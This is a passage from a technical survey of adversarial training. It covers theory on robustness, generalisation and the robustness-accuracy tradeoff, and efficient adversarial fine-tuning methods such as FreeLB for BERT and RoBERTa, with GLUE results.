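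Adversarial training does not necessarily make the loss flat with respect to the model's weights, a property that many researchers associate with good generalisation. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) proves that in logistic regression, larger adversarial perturbations make the loss change more sharply as the weights move, and that random noise has a weaker effect of the same kind. Any benefit from the gradient penalty therefore has to come from making the loss smoother with respect to the inputs.

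### From local robustness to a generalisation bound

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, turned the intuition about smoothness into a theorem. Divide the space of labelled examples into $K$ cells before seeing any training data. A learning algorithm is robust in their sense if, whenever a new example falls into the same cell as a training example, the trained model's losses on the two differ by at most some tolerance $c$. If the loss never exceeds $M$ and the $n$ training examples are independent draws from the data distribution, then with probability at least $1-q$

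$$\big|\,\text{standard risk} - \text{average training loss}\,\big| \;\le\; c + M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/q)}{n}}$$

The proof bounds two errors. With enough training data, the share of training examples in each cell is close to the cell's true probability, and the square root term bounds the difference. Within a cell, the training loss differs from the loss on new examples by at most $c$.

Xu and Mannor's first example almost describes successful adversarial training. Suppose the model's answer does not change within a distance $\gamma$ of any training input. If we divide the input space into cells no wider than $\gamma$, with a separate copy of each cell for each label, then a test example that shares a cell with a correctly classified training example must also be classified correctly, so $c = 0$ for classification errors.

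The difficulty is that $K$, the number of cells, must be small. Even ignoring the term in $q$, keeping the square root below 0.1 for an error between 0 and 1 limits $K$ to about 2,800 for MNLI's 393,000 training pairs and 18 for RTE's 2,500. A 128-token text is a point in 98,304 dimensions, and dividing each coordinate's range in two produces $2^{98{,}304}$ cells. Real texts fill very little of that space, so a better partition might need far fewer, and *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) develops a version of the bound that takes the observed data into account. But for fine-tuned transformers, a cell as small as the norm balls used in training will hardly ever contain both a new text and a training text, and robustness within those balls does not establish that the loss is stable across a cell large enough to contain both.

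Even where it applies, the theorem bounds only the gap between training loss and standard risk. A method that closes the gap by raising the training loss does not lower the standard risk. The converse also fails. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) notes that a model that generalises well need not come from a robust algorithm. Xu and Mannor proved that robustness is necessary for generalisation, but only in a much weaker, asymptotic sense.

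### The bound for invariant classifiers

A second theorem estimates how much a classifier can gain by ignoring changes that do not affect the label. Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers*, assumed that every possible input is a transformed version of some member of a smaller base set. With $T$ transformations, such as $T$ rotations of each picture, an invariant classifier only has to learn the base set, so the bound on its generalisation gap can be smaller by a factor of up to $\sqrt{T}$, which is 2 for four rotations.

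The theorem needs several conditions:

- all $T$ versions of an input have the same correct label, and the classifier gives them exactly the same output;
- the classifier never stretches distances, meaning that a small move in the input produces a move no larger in the output;
- it separates every training example from the other classes by a score of at least $\gamma$;
- different transformations produce inputs more than $\gamma$ apart, and no transformation brings two base inputs closer together.

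The last condition matters for shapes such as a circle. A circle looks the same at every rotation, so a classifier that ignores rotation has no advantage.

Sokolić and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST digits with $T$ = 2, 4 or 8 possible rotations. Rotation-invariant networks always had a smaller gap than conventional ones, and the ratio between the two gaps roughly followed $\sqrt{T}$. The conventional networks did worse than predicted with little data. They did better than predicted with a lot of data, probably because they had learned part of the invariance from examples. On CIFAR-10, the team added a penalty for treating shifted and flipped copies of an image differently. Accuracy rose from 76.7% to 79.1% with 5,000 training images and from 93.7% to 94.5% with 50,000.

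These conditions fit text badly. *Improved Generalization Bounds of Group Invariant / Equivariant Deep Networks* (2019) argues that the split into a base set and transformations is hard to confirm even for simpler data such as graphs. Sentences have no obvious base set. Fine-tuning does not stop a transformer from stretching distances. The spacing condition fits worst, because the theorem guarantees an advantage only for transformations that move an input a long way, while embedding-space training uses perturbations that are deliberately close together.

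Synonym replacement is closer to the theorem's idea, since a new word can be far from the original in embedding space. But taken literally, the formula would give $\sqrt{T} = 9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, for the $9^{20}$ synonym variants of a twenty-word sentence. No classifier's generalisation gap could shrink by that factor, and many of those variants would change the label. The useful lesson is the qualitative one that invariance helps most when it covers real variation in the data that the training set is too small to capture.

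### When robustness discards useful evidence

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which robustness reduces accuracy no matter how much data is available. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability 0.95 and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

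Let $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d} = 0.03$. Any single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. Their average, however, has mean $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of just $1/\sqrt{d} = 0.01$. It gets the label wrong only when it falls more than three standard deviations short of its mean, so

$$\Pr[\text{average is right}] = \Phi(3) = 99.87\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A learner that wants clean accuracy will rely on the average.

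Suppose an attacker can move every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$, which is tiny compared with a standard deviation of 1. Moving all the weak features against the label changes the mean of their average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, so the average is right only 0.13% of the time. The same shift reduces the strong feature from 1 to 0.94 but doesn't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. Adversarial training leads to that classifier, which lowers clean accuracy by almost five points.

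Mixing the two kinds of evidence doesn't avoid the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's clean error on this task is at most $a$, its accuracy under this attack is at most $19a$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

The loss of ordinary accuracy depends on how far the attacker can move the features. With a shift of 0.01, the average is still right 97.7% of the time, which beats the strong feature. Its accuracy drops to the strong feature's 95% only at a shift of about 0.014. For smaller shifts, a learner choosing between the two classifiers would keep the average even under the minimax objective, so training for robustness would not lower ordinary accuracy.

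Stutz and colleagues objected that the attacker in this example changes the correct label. They count a perturbed input as a valid adversarial example only if its original label is still the most probable under the true data distribution. After a shift of 0.06, the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. The opposite label is then typically more than three million times as probable under the true distribution, even with the strong feature taken into account.

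The objection is correct under that definition of a label, but a perturbation is usually said to preserve the label if people would still give the same answer. People may ignore evidence that a classifier can use, and Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why models outscore people on some benchmarks. A sentiment classifier might likewise combine thousands of weak cues, such as slight differences in punctuation between positive and negative reviews. These differences would not change a reader's opinion of a film, but a model that stopped using them would lose accuracy on reviews from the same source.

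The same cues might mislead a model on reviews from another source, so losing them could help. A result on audio is at least consistent with this. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained models on recordings aimed at particular birds and tested them on general soundscapes. Adversarial training raised the models' average-precision score on unaltered test recordings by up to 10.5% in relative terms. The method also perturbed the models' weights during training, so the gain may not come entirely from perturbing the inputs.

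### When correct labels still mislead

In the Tsipras example, no classifier can be both robust and highly accurate. Raghunathan and colleagues showed that accuracy can fall even when a robust and highly accurate classifier exists and every perturbed training example has the correct label.

A 2019 example uses a staircase function. The inputs are numbers, most of them whole, and the correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, so moving an input slightly never changes the correct output. With 40 training points, ordinary training finds a straight line, which is almost right at every whole number, including those missing from the training set. Robust training also has to produce a flat step around each training point, which results in a more complicated curve that does poorly at points outside the training set. With 25,000 examples, the training set covers every step, and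 the robust model becomes more accurate than the ordinary one.

When Raghunathan and colleagues set all the steps to the same height, the simplest function was also the robust one, and robust training helped at every sample size. The perturbations were equally correct in both versions, but fitting them required a more complex model only when the step heights differed.

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in linear regression. Suppose the correct output is $\theta^*\cdot x$ with $\theta^* = (1, 0, 1)$, and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with output 1. Of the many parameter vectors that fit this point, the learner chooses the shortest, (0, 0, 1). Adding a second input, (1, 1, 0), with its correct output of 1, changes the shortest fitting vector to (0.5, 0.5, 1). This halves the error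 in the first parameter but creates an error in the second, which was previously correct.

Whether this helps depends on how much each coordinate varies in the data. With squared loss and uncorrelated coordinates centred on zero, the standard risk is the sum of each squared parameter error times that coordinate's variance. If both variances are 1, the extra point lowers the risk from 1 to 0.5. If the second variance is 10, the risk rises:

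$$1^2\cdot 1 + 0^2\cdot 10 = 1 \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad 0.5^2\cdot 1 + 0.5^2\cdot 10 = 2.75$$

The extra point is harmful because the learner favors short vectors regardless of which errors raise the standard risk most. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that extra data cannot raise the standard risk in this setting if the inputs vary equally in all directions, or if the combined data determine every parameter.

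Unlabelled data can supply the missing information, because they show how the inputs vary. The repair is robust self-training:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way on the labelled data.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a new model, with both the ordinary and the adversarial loss, on all the data.

The new model must handle the perturbations while staying close to the first model's predictions on typical inputs. In the three-parameter example, this means fitting the extra point while changing predictions on unlabelled inputs as little as possible. With variances of 1 and 10, the solution is (0.91, 0.09, 1), and the risk falls to 0.09. For linear regression with exact labels and unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that a model trained by robust self-training never has a higher standard risk than the ordinary model, and that its adversarial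 risk equals its standard risk.

The repair was only partial on CIFAR-10, where they used 500,000 unlabelled images and let each pixel change by up to 8/255.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training (PGD) | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
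| Prediction-consistency penalty | yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |

Robust self-training recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, but ordinary self-training with the same extra images was still 4.6 points ahead. With smaller perturbations, robust self-training beat ordinary training on the labelled images at every training-set size.

The method in the last row extends virtual adversarial training and doesn't use the first model's labels for the unlabelled images. It had the lowest clean accuracy in the table. This resembles Miyato and colleagues' failure on Rotten Tomatoes, where predictions on unlabelled snippets became stable but less often correct.

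### Perturbations that leave the data behind

Stutz and colleagues offered an explanation based on the kind of input an attack produces. Within the space of all possible pixel values, natural images occupy a thin region called the data manifold. An ordinary adversarial example usually lies outside this region, because the attack adds patterns that no camera or pen would make. An attack can also stay within the region, for instance by changing the slant or thickness of a handwritten digit until the classifier fails. An image found that way could have appeared in the test set, so a mistake on it is an ordinary generalisation error.

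To separate the two cases, they generated letters from 1,000 fonts with random shifts, rotations and changes of scale, so that they knew the manifold exactly. Ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold at almost a right angle. Training on them made the task harder, since the network had to learn about seemingly random patterns as well as letters. The network needed about 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of ordinary training. Training on adversarial examples within the manifold lowered the test error, especially when data were scarce.

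For real images the manifold is unknown, so Stutz and colleagues approximated it with generative models. The benefit remained clear on handwritten characters but shrank on pictures of clothing, where the approximation was worse. Adversarially chosen shifts, rotations and rescalings restored the benefit on clothing and worked better than random ones.

By this account, adversarial training in embedding space should lower ordinary accuracy, because almost no point in a norm ball around a sentence's embeddings corresponds to text. A fluent synonym replacement stays much closer to the manifold. The theory allows for an exception on simple datasets, where off-manifold perturbations may prevent overfitting. Either the gains on text fall under that exception, or leaving the manifold matters less for embeddings, which training can rearrange, than for pixels.

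Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, also attributed the loss of ordinary accuracy to the mismatch between clean and adversarial images, but they traced much of it to batch normalisation. This component rescales a network's internal values using their mean and variance over the current batch of images. If half the batch is adversarial, the mean and variance are computed over both kinds of image and suit neither. Their method, AdvProp, keeps separate statistics for clean and adversarial images, shares all the other layers, and uses only the clean statistics at test time.

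AdvProp improved accuracy on ImageNet, where earlier attempts had reduced it. The accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, the largest network in the main comparison, rose from 84.5% to 85.2%. For ResNets, an older family of networks, the improvement depended on keeping separate statistics for clean and adversarial images. Training ResNet-50 on a mixture of the two with shared statistics lowered its accuracy by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4.

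But EfficientNet-B7 achieved most of the gain even with shared statistics, reaching 85.1%. Xie and colleagues attributed this to a larger network and weaker attacks, since earlier experiments had allowed each pixel to change four times as much. Accuracy for EfficientNet-B0, the smallest network, rose from 77.3% without adversarial examples to 77.6% with the smallest perturbations, but fell to 77.1% with the largest.

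BERT and RoBERTa largely avoid this source of harm because they use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each token. Perturbed and clean examples in a batch therefore cannot distort each other's values. This removes one reason to expect adversarial training to lower ordinary accuracy in language models, though it does not explain why accuracy would rise.

### When to expect a gain

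The theories are more consistent about perturbation size than about the amount of data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST when training images were few and reduced it when they were many. Raghunathan and colleagues contradicted this in 2019. In their experiments, the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew, and on MNIST adversarial training did better than ordinary training with small training sets and matched it with large ones. They traced the disagreement on MNIST to a different initialisation that made their optimisation work better.

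In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) showed how both patterns can arise in a simple problem with two normally distributed classes and a linear loss. Against a weak adversary, more data always improved the robust model's performance on unaltered inputs. Against a medium one, more data helped, then hurt, then helped again. Against a strong one, more data made performance worse almost from the start. A large dataset therefore does not prevent an excessive perturbation from harming ordinary performance. With a small perturbation, adversarial training can be expected to help most where labels are scarce and ordinary training overfits, so RTE should gain more than the much larger MNLI.

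Pretraining may also help. Robust self-training works because unlabelled inputs help identify which directions matter in typical data, and a pretrained encoder has already learned from a lot of unlabelled text. The theorem does not cover pretraining, because pretraining does not keep the fine-tuned model close to an ordinary one.

The sentence about amateurish acting showed that labels must be correct, but the staircase example shows that correct labels are not enough. The model must also be able to fit the perturbed examples without becoming much more complicated. This is easier for a large network, and easier still if the simplest good solution already has the required invariance.

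Finally, the perturbation must not erase evidence that the model needs on the test data. How often it does so depends on the task, so there may be no general answer to whether robustness and accuracy conflict. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a survey, reports the view that the conflict comes from current training methods and is not inherent. AdvProp's results on ImageNet support that view, but they cannot rule out an inherent conflict in tasks like the one Tsipras and colleagues built.

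For fine-tuned language models, these conditions suggest that adversarial training should raise accuracy most readily when the perturbations and the dataset are small and the labels depend on the broad meaning of a text. Experiments with pretrained models began to test this in 2019. Harm seems most likely on CoLA, where the labels mark whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. The dataset's small size should favour a gain, but an extra "s" can make a sentence ungrammatical, and a model that learned to ignore such slight changes would lose evidence it needs.

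## 2019: Adversarial fine-tuning of pretrained models with FreeLB

Testing these predictions on BERT and RoBERTa took a lot of computation. K-step PGD runs the whole model forwards and backwards K times to find a perturbation, then once more to update the weights. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) estimated that this takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, their ordinary training took 13 hours, while training against seven-step PGD took 90. Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", to get more training out of the same passes.

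### Three ways to reuse gradients

A backward pass from the loss to the input goes through every layer, so it can also compute the gradients for the weights with almost no extra computation. FreeAT, YOPO and FreeLB all use these weight gradients, while PGD does not use them during its K search steps.

Shafahi and colleagues' FreeAT updates the weights at every search step. It trains on the same minibatch (the small group of examples used for one update) m times in a row. Each repeat provides one gradient for changing the weights to lower the loss and another for changing the perturbation to raise it. Dividing the number of epochs, or passes through the training set, by m keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training. With eight repeats, FreeAT took 13 hours on CIFAR-10 and reached 86.0% clean accuracy and 46.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, close to the 87.3% and 45.8%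 of PGD training. Vision papers, such as *SORA* (2026), still use FreeAT as a baseline.

In FreeAT, each perturbation step uses a gradient from weights that have since changed, and each weight update uses a perturbation built for the previous weights. Zhu and colleagues call this drawback the stale gradient problem and suggest that large steps make it worse. *Fast is better than free* (2020) points out that FreeAT also starts each minibatch with the perturbation left over from the previous one.

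YOPO, from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, keeps the weights fixed during the search and adds up the weight gradients for a single update at the end. It also makes extra search steps cheap. By the chain rule, the gradient for the perturbation is

$$\nabla_\delta L = J_0(X+\delta)^\top p$$

where $J_0$ is the matrix of derivatives of the network's first layer and $p$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output. Computing $p$ requires a full pass, but $J_0$ involves only one layer. YOPO-m-n therefore makes m full passes and, after each, holds $p$ constant for n updates of the perturbation. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, YOPO matched PGD's accuracy under attack in about a quarter to a fifth of the time.

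Zhu and colleagues objected that if the first layer is linear, $J_0$ is constant too, so all n updates add the same vector and are equivalent to one step n times as long. They also noted that the theory behind YOPO assumes a smoother loss than the tested networks have, which left it unclear why YOPO worked. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) gave a convergence analysis for updates with frozen gradients.

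| Method | Full passes per minibatch | Weight updates per minibatch | Inputs that determine the weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | the unaltered input |
| K-step PGD | K + 1 | 1 | the final perturbed input |
| FreeAT | m | m | each perturbed input in turn |
| YOPO-m-n | m, plus cheap first-layer steps | 1 | m perturbed inputs, summed |
| FreeLB | K | 1 | K perturbed inputs, averaged |

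FreeLB is close to YOPO without the first-layer steps. It is "free" only in comparison with PGD. It does not reduce the number of epochs, so fine-tuning with three search steps takes about three times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

### The algorithm

For each minibatch, FreeLB does the following:

1. **Choose a random start.** If the perturbation contains $N$ numbers, draw each one uniformly between $-\epsilon/\sqrt N$ and $\epsilon/\sqrt N$ to form $\delta_0$. Set the running total $G$ of weight gradients to zero.
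2. **Run one full pass** on $X + \delta_{t-1}$, beginning with $t = 1$, and compute the gradients for both the weights and the perturbation.
3. **Accumulate.** Add $1/K$ of the weight gradient to $G$.
4. **Climb.** Take one PGD step of length $\alpha$ from $\delta_{t-1}$ to $\delta_t$, staying within the ball of radius $\epsilon$.
5. **Repeat** steps 2 to 4 until there have been K passes.
6. **Update the weights once:** $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau G$, where $\tau$ is the learning rate.

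After $t$ steps of length $\alpha$, the perturbation cannot be further than $\alpha t$ from its random start. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe the algorithm as an approximate solution to

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\frac1K\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\;\max_{\delta_t\in I_t} L(\theta, X+\delta_t, y)\right], \qquad I_t = \{\delta : \lVert\delta-\delta_0\rVert\le\alpha t,\ \lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon\}$$

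This replaces the worst case in the minimax objective with an average over K growing regions. It has the same effect as training on a batch K times larger, hence the name FreeLB, short for "Free Large-Batch". Zhu and colleagues also cited the bound for invariant classifiers as a reason to expect better generalisation than from PGD, although the bound's conditions fit text poorly.

The region $I_0$ contains only the random start, so the first term of the average involves no maximisation. The last ascent step, from $\delta_{K-1}$ to $\delta_K$, has no effect on the weights, because the algorithm stops before running the model on $\delta_K$. With K = 2, therefore, half of the training loss comes from inputs with random noise, half comes from inputs with noise plus one adversarial step, and none comes from unaltered inputs.

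We can treat the linear classifier from the first section as a model with a two-dimensional embedding. Its weights are (3, 4), the input is (0.4, 0.2), and the loss on the unaltered input is 0.127. In this example, $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.06$, K = 2, and the random start is (0.05, −0.02).

| Pass | Perturbation | Perturbed input | Margin | Loss | Gradient for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
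| 1 | (0.050, −0.020) | (0.450, 0.180) | 2.07 | 0.119 | (−0.050, −0.020) |
| 2 | (0.014, −0.068) | (0.414, 0.132) | 1.77 | 0.157 | (−0.060, −0.019) |

The random start happens to make the input easier. The first climb adds 0.06 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (−0.036, −0.048), giving the perturbation in the second row. Its length is 0.069, so it needs no projection. The second climb gives (−0.022, −0.116), whose length is 0.118, so projection shortens it to (−0.019, −0.098). FreeLB then discards this perturbation and updates the weights with the average of the two gradients, (−0.055, −0.020). With a learning rate of 1, the new weights are (3.055, 4.020).

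Two-step PGD from the same start would run a third pass on the final perturbation and train only on that perturbation, where the loss is 0.192. The true maximum loss in the ball is 0.201. FreeLB trains on an average loss of only 0.138, well below the maximum in the minimax objective.

The published settings are mild as well. Each component of the random starting perturbation has a mean square of $\epsilon^2/(3N)$, so in many dimensions its length is nearly always close to $\epsilon/\sqrt3$, or 0.58$\epsilon$. For CoLA, Zhu and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.2$ and three steps of 0.025. The starting perturbation is about 0.115 long and the three steps add at most 0.075, so the total stays below 0.2 and the projection is never needed. The adversarial part of the perturbation is shorter than the random part, but it raises the loss far more for its length. FreeLB++, a later version intended as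 a defence, takes more steps over a larger region.

### Reusing the dropout mask

RoBERTa uses dropout during fine-tuning, so each pass randomly switches off a different set of units, known as the mask. This interferes with the search because each mask in effect gives a different network, and a step that raises the loss under one mask may not raise it under the next. FreeLB therefore draws one mask per minibatch and keeps it for all K passes.

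Zhu and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa-large. The median RTE accuracy over five runs was 85.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, 87.1% with FreeLB and a new mask at each step, and 88.1% with FreeLB and the same mask at each step. On CoLA, the scores were 67.6, 69.3 and 71.1. Keeping the same mask accounted for about two fifths of the gain on RTE and half on CoLA, but the one-point difference on RTE is smaller than the spread between runs.

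The same experiments included YOPO with three full passes and the same total movement of the perturbation. It scored 87.1% on RTE and 70.4 or 69.9 on CoLA, depending on the number of first-layer updates. It required more computation than FreeLB, and the extra updates brought no visible benefit.

### Results on GLUE and two question-answering tests

The clearest comparison uses GLUE's development sets, which are labelled examples reserved for checking models before the official test. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large separately on each task with five random seeds. The figures below are medians, with standard deviations in brackets. STS-B is a GLUE task in which the model rates how similar two sentences are.

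| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | FreeLB | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 67.57 (1.3) | 71.12 (0.9) | 3.55 |
| RTE | 85.61 (1.7) | 88.13 (1.2) | 2.52 |
| MRPC | 90.69 (0.5) | 91.42 (0.7) | 0.73 |
| STS-B | 92.20 (0.2) | 92.67 (0.1) | 0.47 |
| SST-2 | 96.56 (0.3) | 96.79 (0.2) | 0.23 |

The baseline scores for the three largest tasks come from RoBERTa's developers. FreeLB raised accuracy on MNLI from 90.2% to 90.6%. It also gained 0.4 points on identifying duplicate questions and 0.3 points on judging whether a passage answers a question.

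The gains on CoLA and STS-B are large compared with the variation between seeds. The gain on RTE is about seven of its roughly 280 development examples, and the gain on MRPC is three of about 400. FreeLB also improved ALBERT, another pretrained encoder, on all eight tasks, raising its CoLA score from 71.4 to 73.1.

The results partly match the theory. Gains were much larger on the small datasets CoLA and RTE than on MNLI. But the largest gain was on CoLA, where the previous section gave reasons to expect harm. One possible explanation, which no experiment tested, is that Zhu and colleagues chose the step size for each task and used the smallest on CoLA. Perturbations that small may smooth the model without erasing the difference between "compare" and "compares".

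FreeLB has three settings that ordinary fine-tuning lacks (the radius, the step size and the number of steps). Zhu and colleagues reported the best combination for each task, which also gave FreeLB an advantage. The scores that GLUE's server computes on hidden test sets are a useful check.

FreeLB raised the overall test score of BERT-base, the smaller standard BERT model, from 78.3 to 79.4. Scores rose from 66.4% to 70.1% on RTE, from 52.1 to 54.5 on CoLA and from 84.6% to 85.7% on MNLI, while accuracy on MRPC fell from 84.8% to 83.5%. These single-model results support the claim that FreeLB improves generalisation beyond the development data.

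For RoBERTa-large, the overall score rose from 88.5 to 88.8. The FreeLB entry used an ensemble of seven models for each task, and for RTE, MRPC and STS-B it started from models already fine-tuned on MNLI. The gains on RTE and CoLA were only 0.5 and 0.2 points, far smaller than on the development sets. An ensemble already smooths out some of the errors of individual models, so FreeLB may have had less to correct. The scores also come from a single submission, so their variation across runs is unknown.

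FreeLB had similar effects on question answering. On ARC, which consists of school science questions, it raised RoBERTa-large's test accuracy from 84.1% to 84.8% on the easier part and from 64.4% to 65.4% on the harder one. With extra training data from related tasks, the FreeLB model reached 85.4% and 67.8%, higher than the best leaderboard entries at the time. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, FreeLB raised accuracy on the development set from 77.6% to 78.8%, but its test accuracy was 72.2%, compared with the published 72.1% for RoBERTa.

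These were leading scores in 2019, but they are of little use for judging language models now. RoBERTa with FreeLB was already above GLUE's human baseline of 87.1, which came from non-experts who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. By January 2022 the top entry had reached 91.3, according to *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (2023). *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes GLUE as effectively solved within about two years of its release. This is not unusual, as *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that 29 of 60 language benchmarks could no longer reliably separate the best models. GLUE remains useful here for comparing two ways of fine-tuning the same encoder.

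### Whether embedding robustness explains the gain

Zhu and colleagues argued that FreeLB generalises better because it makes the model more stable around each input. To test this, they took one model per training method on each of three tasks and used PGD to search for the largest increase in loss. They ran the search on the development examples that every model classified correctly, which numbered 227 for RTE, 850 for CoLA and 355 for MRPC.

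In the table below, both loss columns give medians in units of 0.0001. The fourth column is an estimate of how far the margin $m$ fell, calculated from the median losses before and after the perturbation. All three tasks have two labels, so the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$ and $m$ can be calculated from it.

| Task and training | Loss increase | Loss on unaltered input | Implied fall in margin | Development score |
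|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, ordinary | 5.1 | 4.5 | 0.76 | 86.7 |
| RTE, PGD | 4.7 | 6.2 | 0.56 | 87.4 |
| RTE, FreeLB | 3.0 | 4.1 | 0.55 | 89.2 |
| CoLA, ordinary | 6.1 | 5.2 | 0.78 | 69.9 |
| CoLA, PGD | 128.2 | 436.1 | 0.26 | 70.8 |
| CoLA, FreeLB | 1.4 | 7.2 | 0.18 | 71.4 |
| MRPC, ordinary | 102 | 19 | 1.86 | 91.7 |
| MRPC, PGD | 57 | 54 | 0.72 | 91.2 |
| MRPC, FreeLB | 36 | 27 | 0.85 | 91.2 |

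FreeLB has the smallest median loss increase on all three tasks, which Zhu and colleagues considered consistent with the accuracy results. The results are consistent on RTE, but on CoLA the PGD model scores higher than the ordinary model even though its loss increase is about twenty times as large. On MRPC, the FreeLB model is slightly less accurate than the ordinary model, although its loss increase is only about a third as large.

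The CoLA anomaly may come from the choice of measure. The PGD model is less confident, with a typical loss of 0.044 on unaltered inputs, compared with 0.0005 for the ordinary model. The same fall in margin adds much more loss when the margin is small. Measured by the implied fall in margin, the PGD model is about three times as stable as the ordinary one, and the three models rank in the same order as their scores. This estimate is rough because it combines medians that may come from different examples.

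Changing the measure does not make the MRPC results fit the explanation, because both adversarially trained models are more stable than the ordinary one but score half a point lower. This is weak evidence against the explanation, since half a point is only two sentence pairs. The agreement on RTE is also weak evidence, since there is only one model for each method and task.

The medians also don't reflect the largest increases, which matter most. On RTE, the ordinary model's median increase is 0.0005 but the standard deviation is about 1.5, so a few examples must have very large increases. How the models compare on those examples depends on how Zhu and colleagues set the radius. For each example, they shrank the ball until one reference model correctly classified every point that the search found. When the FreeLB model was the reference, the standard deviation on RTE was 0.16 for FreeLB and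 1.01 for PGD. When the PGD model was the reference, it was 1.11 for FreeLB and 0.18 for PGD.

Finally, the analysis leaves out every example that any of the models got wrong, and differences in accuracy between the models come from those examples. It shows that FreeLB made RoBERTa's loss flatter around typical, easy inputs, but it cannot show that this caused the extra correct answers.

### Token-level limits

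FreeLB sets one limit for the whole sentence and starts each search from fresh noise. Li and Qiu (2020) argued in *TAVAT* that neither choice accounts for text being made of recurring words. Their method keeps FreeLB's loop and sentence-level perturbation, and adds a second perturbation $\eta$ with two new features.

The first is a perturbation vocabulary, a table with one stored vector for each token. When the word "film" appears in a minibatch, its part of $\eta$ starts from the vector that training left there the last time the word appeared. The second is a scaling factor for each position $i$,

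$$n_i = \frac{\lVert\eta_i\rVert}{\max_j \lVert\eta_j\rVert}$$

which multiplies that token's perturbation after each step. If the perturbations of two words have lengths 0.04 and 0.01, the factors are 1 and 0.25. This concentrates the perturbation on the words to which the loss is most sensitive.

On the RTE development set, BERT-base with FreeLB scored 70.0%. Adding the vocabulary alone raised this to 72.5%, adding the token-level limits alone raised it to 73.0%, and adding both raised it to 74.0%. The advantage was smaller on the RTE test set, at 71.0% against 70.1% for FreeLB. The abstract reports an overall GLUE score of 80.9, but the test scores for the individual tasks average about 79.7, which is 0.3 points above FreeLB, if the one missing task is unchanged from FreeLB.

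A further experiment raises doubts about how much of the RTE gain needs an adversary at every update. Li and Qiu added the finished perturbation vocabulary to BERT's embeddings and fine-tuned normally. RTE accuracy rose from 63.5% to 72.0%, and even a vocabulary learned on CoLA raised it to 70.0%. On MRPC, the same procedure recovered less than half of the gain from adversarial training. The 63.5% baseline was low compared with BERT-base's 66.4% on the test set, so some of the RTE improvement may reflect a poor baseline run.

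### Targeted perturbations

A model usually makes some mistakes more often than others. On MNLI, for example, BERT tends to label entailments and contradictions "neutral" more often than it makes the reverse mistake. Pereira, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding*, used this imbalance to choose the direction of the perturbation.

Their algorithm keeps a running tally of how often the model confuses each correct label with each wrong one. For every training example it draws a wrong label $y_t$ in proportion to that tally, then moves the perturbation so that the loss for the wrong label falls:

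$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\big(\delta - \eta\,\nabla_\delta L(\theta, X+\delta, y_t)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. If 80% of the mistakes on entailments are "neutral", 80% of the perturbations for entailments will push towards "neutral". The weight update then combines the ordinary loss with a virtual adversarial loss, which penalises the change in prediction. One search step was enough, so training took about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

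With BERT-base, the average score on GLUE's development sets was 81.5 for ordinary fine-tuning, 83.5 for FreeLB, 83.7 for untargeted virtual adversarial training and 84.2 for the targeted version. Because the last two methods differ only in how they choose the perturbation, targeting adds at most half a point.

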